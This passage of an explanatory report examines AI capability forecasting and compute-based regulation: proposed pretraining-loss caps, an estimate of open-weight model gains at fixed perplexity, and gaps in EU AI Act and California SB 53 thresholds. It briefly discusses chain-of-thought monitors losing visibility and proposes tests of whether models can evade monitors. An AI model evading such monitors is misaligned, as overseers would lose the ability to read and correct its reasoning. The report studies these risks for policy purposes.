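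OpenAI has the opposite worry, because it found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this finding but expects the models used as monitors to improve too.

That finding also matters for forecasting, because pretraining loss may track quite closely what a model can do without a chain of thought. That ability depends mostly on what the model learned before reasoning training, while o1 and o3 differ from GPT-4o in their long chains of thought. Loss would then be a fair guide to a model's immediate answers but a poor guide to what it can do after thinking for an hour.

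Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so the two proposals are closer than the argument suggests. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to pretraining loss.

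### Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models

Kaplan's examples show that capability can rise while loss stays constant, but he picked them to make that point. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how fast this happens in general. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so Ivanov could test many base models on the same text and avoid incompatible scales.

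The sample consists of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of each base model on web pages, code and other text, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted it for differences between tokenizers. A linear formula was then fitted to the public index scores of the finished models:

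score = a + b × log-perplexity + g × release date

The constant g is the number of points that models gain per year when perplexity stays the same. Ivanov found that g was 6.9, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points per year overall, so g was 52% of the total. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, the interval for that share is 35% to 75%.

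The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores, and the result hardly changed when Ivanov used only code or only web pages. This is somewhat reassuring about OpenAI's chart, which uses only code. However, perplexities on individual data sets did not always agree so well, and OpenAI's codebase is more like an individual data set than a broad mixture.

If the same rate applied under a cap, progress would be about half as fast. An improvement that would otherwise take two years would take almost four, or from 2.7 to 5.7 years across Ivanov's interval. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most roughly halve the pace, but that this may still be better than no slowdown, or even the right amount.

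### Why the 52% may not carry over

Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate applies to closed models. It might be too low for them, because the sample contains only reasoning models and so leaves out the jump from ordinary chat models to reasoning models. Anthropic's three Sonnet models span that jump and gained 10.5 points in eight months at the same loss, or almost 16 points per year, though on Anthropic's version of the index.

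It might also be too high. Open-weight developers can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, much as DeepSeek trained its small models on R1's outputs. Some of the open-weight developers' gains at fixed perplexity may therefore come from better pretraining at another company. If every laboratory stopped at the same loss, there would be fewer stronger models to learn from.

A cap would also change how laboratories behave, which estimates from past data cannot capture. Laboratories would move staff and compute from pretraining to post-training and test-time compute, and progress at a fixed loss would probably speed up at first. But the formula assumes that perplexity and time have separate effects that add together. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with more pretraining gained more from the same increase in reinforcement learning. If language models behave the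 same way, post-training would yield less with a capped base model than it does now, and the cap could slow progress by more than the half that Ivanov treats as the maximum.

A cap wouldn't stop researchers from finding better pretraining methods, either, and Larsen and colleagues warn that these would accumulate unused. If laboratories later lifted the cap, or one of them broke it, capability could quickly jump to nearly the level it would have reached without the cap. A forecaster who extended the slow trend from the capped years would then badly underestimate capability. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they think a delay is valuable and developers could improve an imperfect standard later.

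### Potential and performance

Pachocki and Kaplan can both be right if loss sets a model's potential and post-training determines how much of it the model shows. Raschka describes the stages similarly, saying that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training makes that knowledge accessible, and the scaffold lets the model apply it. On this view, the abilities of o1 and o3 were already within reach of a base model about as good as GPT-4o's, and reinforcement learning brought them out.

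The published figures support parts of this account. GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o is evidence that better pretraining raises capability. The 2026 Claude models are weaker evidence because their post-training changed too. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have equal losses, as do the three Sonnet models, which shows that large capability gains can come after pretraining. Ivanov's estimate suggests that later stages and better base models have contributed roughly equally to the gains in recent open-weight models.

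None of the figures shows that a given loss limits how capable a model can become. GPT-4o scored 127 in 2024, o3 scored 149 a year later with almost the same loss, and nobody has shown how high a model with that loss could score. A laboratory could test for a limit by giving an old base model today's post-training, tools and token budgets. If the result fell far short of current models, the old loss would have been a real limit, but if it came close, loss would be much less useful for forecasting than Pachocki hopes.

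Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that laboratories could produce a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone, using base models they already have. That system could then help build stronger ones despite the cap. In that case, it would be wrong to expect the next large change in Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70, because the change could come from a model OpenAI has already pretrained.

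## Laws that set thresholds by training compute

A cap on pretraining loss is still a proposal, but the European Union and California already have laws that use training compute to decide which AI models need closer oversight. Lawmakers chose compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. If post-training and test-time compute can raise capability without adding much to total training compute, these laws may miss models as capable as the ones they cover.

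### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

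The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left the compute threshold unchanged. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, describes changes such as later deadlines for high-risk AI systems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an official copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25 and marks no amendment to the article.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to updating its parameters. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

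| Use of compute | Counts towards the EU threshold? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, under the general rule |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded examples |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Safety tests and exploratory research | No |
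| Customers' test-time compute | No |

If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the threshold. The compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning presumably counts too, even for attempts that contribute nothing to its training.

### California's threshold at 10^26 FLOP

California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher. As enacted in September 2025, it counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or test-time compute. A company that modifies another developer's model apparently has to add the original training compute to its own, though the wording is not entirely clear.

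SB 53 mainly requires developers to be open about their models and safety practices. It also places heavier duties on companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

### A model just under the EU threshold

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and then uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The total is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just under the EU threshold and less than a tenth of California's.

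A customer who lets the model generate 100 million tokens on one task uses about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. After 475,000 such runs, customers would have used as much compute as training did, but the total counted toward the threshold would still be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Larger token budgets might let the model solve much harder tasks, as they did in AISI's tests, but they cannot take it over the threshold.

Ten times as much reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Any further training by the same developer counts towards the same model, even after release. The rule will therefore cover developers who greatly expand reinforcement learning, but it will miss effective training that adds too little compute to cross the threshold. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used at most roughly 2% as much compute as its pretraining, yet its AIME score was double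 that of DeepSeek's ordinary chat model.

The example is realistic. Microsoft AI's reasoning model used roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and mid-training, so whether it crossed the EU threshold depends on how much compute went into reinforcement learning and private synthetic data.

Estimates near the threshold are also uncertain. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so a developer could report 9.5 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was as high as 1.2 × 10^25.

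### Further training by another company

The EU treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the new model only if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission sets the threshold for a significant change at a third of the compute used to train the original model, which is about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the model in the example.

This leaves a gap, because the duty to notify the Commission can depend on who does the additional training. If the original developer added 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training, the total would be 1.15 × 10^25 and the developer would have to notify the Commission. If another company did the same training, it would use well below a third of the original compute and normally would not have to notify. If that company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit for a model without systemic-risk status falls to a third of 10^23 FLOP.

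The European Commission expects few current modifications to reach a third of the original compute and calls the rule mainly forward-looking. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommended a lower threshold of 15% for a US executive order that has since been rescinded. The paper based this figure on evidence that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% once it used 14.4% of the original compute. R1-Zero gained far more from a much smaller share, so even 15% looks too high for reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

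### Ord's argument about test-time compute

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that growth in test-time compute weakens the link between training compute and dangerous capabilities. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more test-time compute than usual and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. The model is below both thresholds, even though it performs like a model that is above them.

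The example is somewhat optimistic about what test-time compute can do. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more test-time compute usually has the same effect as about 100 times more training compute. For mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more has the same effect as 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. Ord also accepts that current methods often reach a plateau. Even a much smaller effect would matter near the threshold. If test-time compute made up for a factor of two in training compute, the model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the EU threshold.

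Long runs are expensive but still pose a risk, because someone planning an attack may need only a few good answers. Ord gives the example of information on how to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Running a model at 100,000 times the usual compute would be impossible for every customer but might be affordable for a handful of tasks, and more models could then reach a dangerous level.

### Compute used inside a laboratory

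Ord distinguishes between test-time compute used to serve customers and that used inside a laboratory to train the next model. Using more compute to serve customers makes each task more expensive. If a new model needs 100 times as much compute per task, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, so its immediate effect on the world is smaller. Stealing the model is also less attractive to anyone who wants to use it widely, because the thief still has to pay to run it.

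The second can produce a better model that needs little compute to run. A laboratory lets a model reason for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeats the process with that model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. In each round, copies of the network played 25,000 games with the help of search, and the network then learned to predict the moves selected by the search. Within 36 hours, it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The final network played at a professional level even without search. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a laboratory use this method successfully on language models.

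Compute used in this way generally counts as training compute, so it could push a model over the EU threshold. But the duties apply only once a developer places the model on the EU market, and Ord warns that a laboratory could greatly improve its best model without outsiders knowing. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap a little by treating a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. It isn't clear whether writing training data for the next commercial model would qualify.

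Distillation creates another gap. Suppose a laboratory trains a 500-billion-parameter teacher with 10^26 FLOP and never releases it. The teacher generates a trillion tokens of private training data, which takes 10^24 FLOP, and the laboratory trains a smaller model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model's total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which counts generating the data but not training the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos had suggested allowing for a compute saving of up to tenfold when developers reuse models like this, which would put the smaller model well over the threshold.

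### Why regulators still use training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, defends compute as the best measure available before a model is released. Capability tests need a trained model, but a developer can estimate compute before training starts, from the number of chips and the planned running time or from the 6ND formula. Outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to check it without seeing the model. Since compute costs money, a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford the extra duties.

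Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between compute and capability has weakened, partly because of test-time compute and synthetic data. They therefore recommend using the threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. Such a filter doesn't need to predict exactly what a model can do, especially if regulators can correct its mistakes.

The EU can correct the threshold's mistakes in both directions. A developer over the threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, using actual or forecast benchmark results. These forecasts can come from scaling analyses, so a forecast that left out tools and long reasoning could help a developer avoid duties that should apply. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe their training techniques, expected tool use and context length.

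The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions reach, scalability and scaffolding as possible sources of systemic risk in such models. The Commission could therefore designate the model in the example. But its developer has no duty to report it, so officials or the panel would first have to notice what it can do.

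### Where to set the threshold

Much of the pressure on the EU has been to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26, because 10^25 covers too many older models that probably don't pose systemic risks. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on local companies.

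The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it plans to review it in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that the Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months.

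A higher threshold would give regulators a more manageable list of models, but it would also exempt more models that can make up for less training with longer reasoning. Erben and colleagues note that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability.

### Capability tests, token budgets and company-level rules

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting test-time compute towards the threshold. In an earlier essay for Forethought, Ord points out a serious problem with this: the result would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. One customer might spend a thousand tokens on a task and another might spend 100 million, and the developer can't know either number before release.

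Ord suggests a second, lower threshold instead. The rules would cover any model pretrained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model pretrained with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP that was then post-trained to use long reasoning. This would cover the model in the example, but regulators would have to decide which kinds of post-training qualify.

Another option is to test capabilities directly. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose combining several benchmark scores into one measure and comparing the result with that of a reference model the regulator chooses. They would update the method every six months and take steps to stop companies from deliberately scoring badly. Their suggested benchmarks include GPQA Diamond, HumanEval and the hardest level of MATH, on which R1-Zero had already reached about 90%. These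 tests would barely separate current leading models, and short questions can't measure what an agent does with a large token budget.

Two other studies for the Commission's research centre propose broader criteria. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks, and *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* considers how widely people use a model.

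Ord also favours capability tests, provided evaluators allow large test-time budgets. The EU could use such tests to classify models under the existing Act, but California couldn't use them that way under SB 53. The EU's code of practice already requires developers of the most advanced models to account for test-time compute when they assess risks. This requirement applies only after a model has been classified, so it doesn't help with models that stay below the threshold.

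Ord thinks rules for whole companies may work better for models that a laboratory keeps to itself, and cites a 2025 proposal by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment. Ord would also have companies disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future. Company-level rules would depend less on how a laboratory divided its compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models, but regulators would still need a way to choose which companies to cover. California partly does this with a revenue test, but the test applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.
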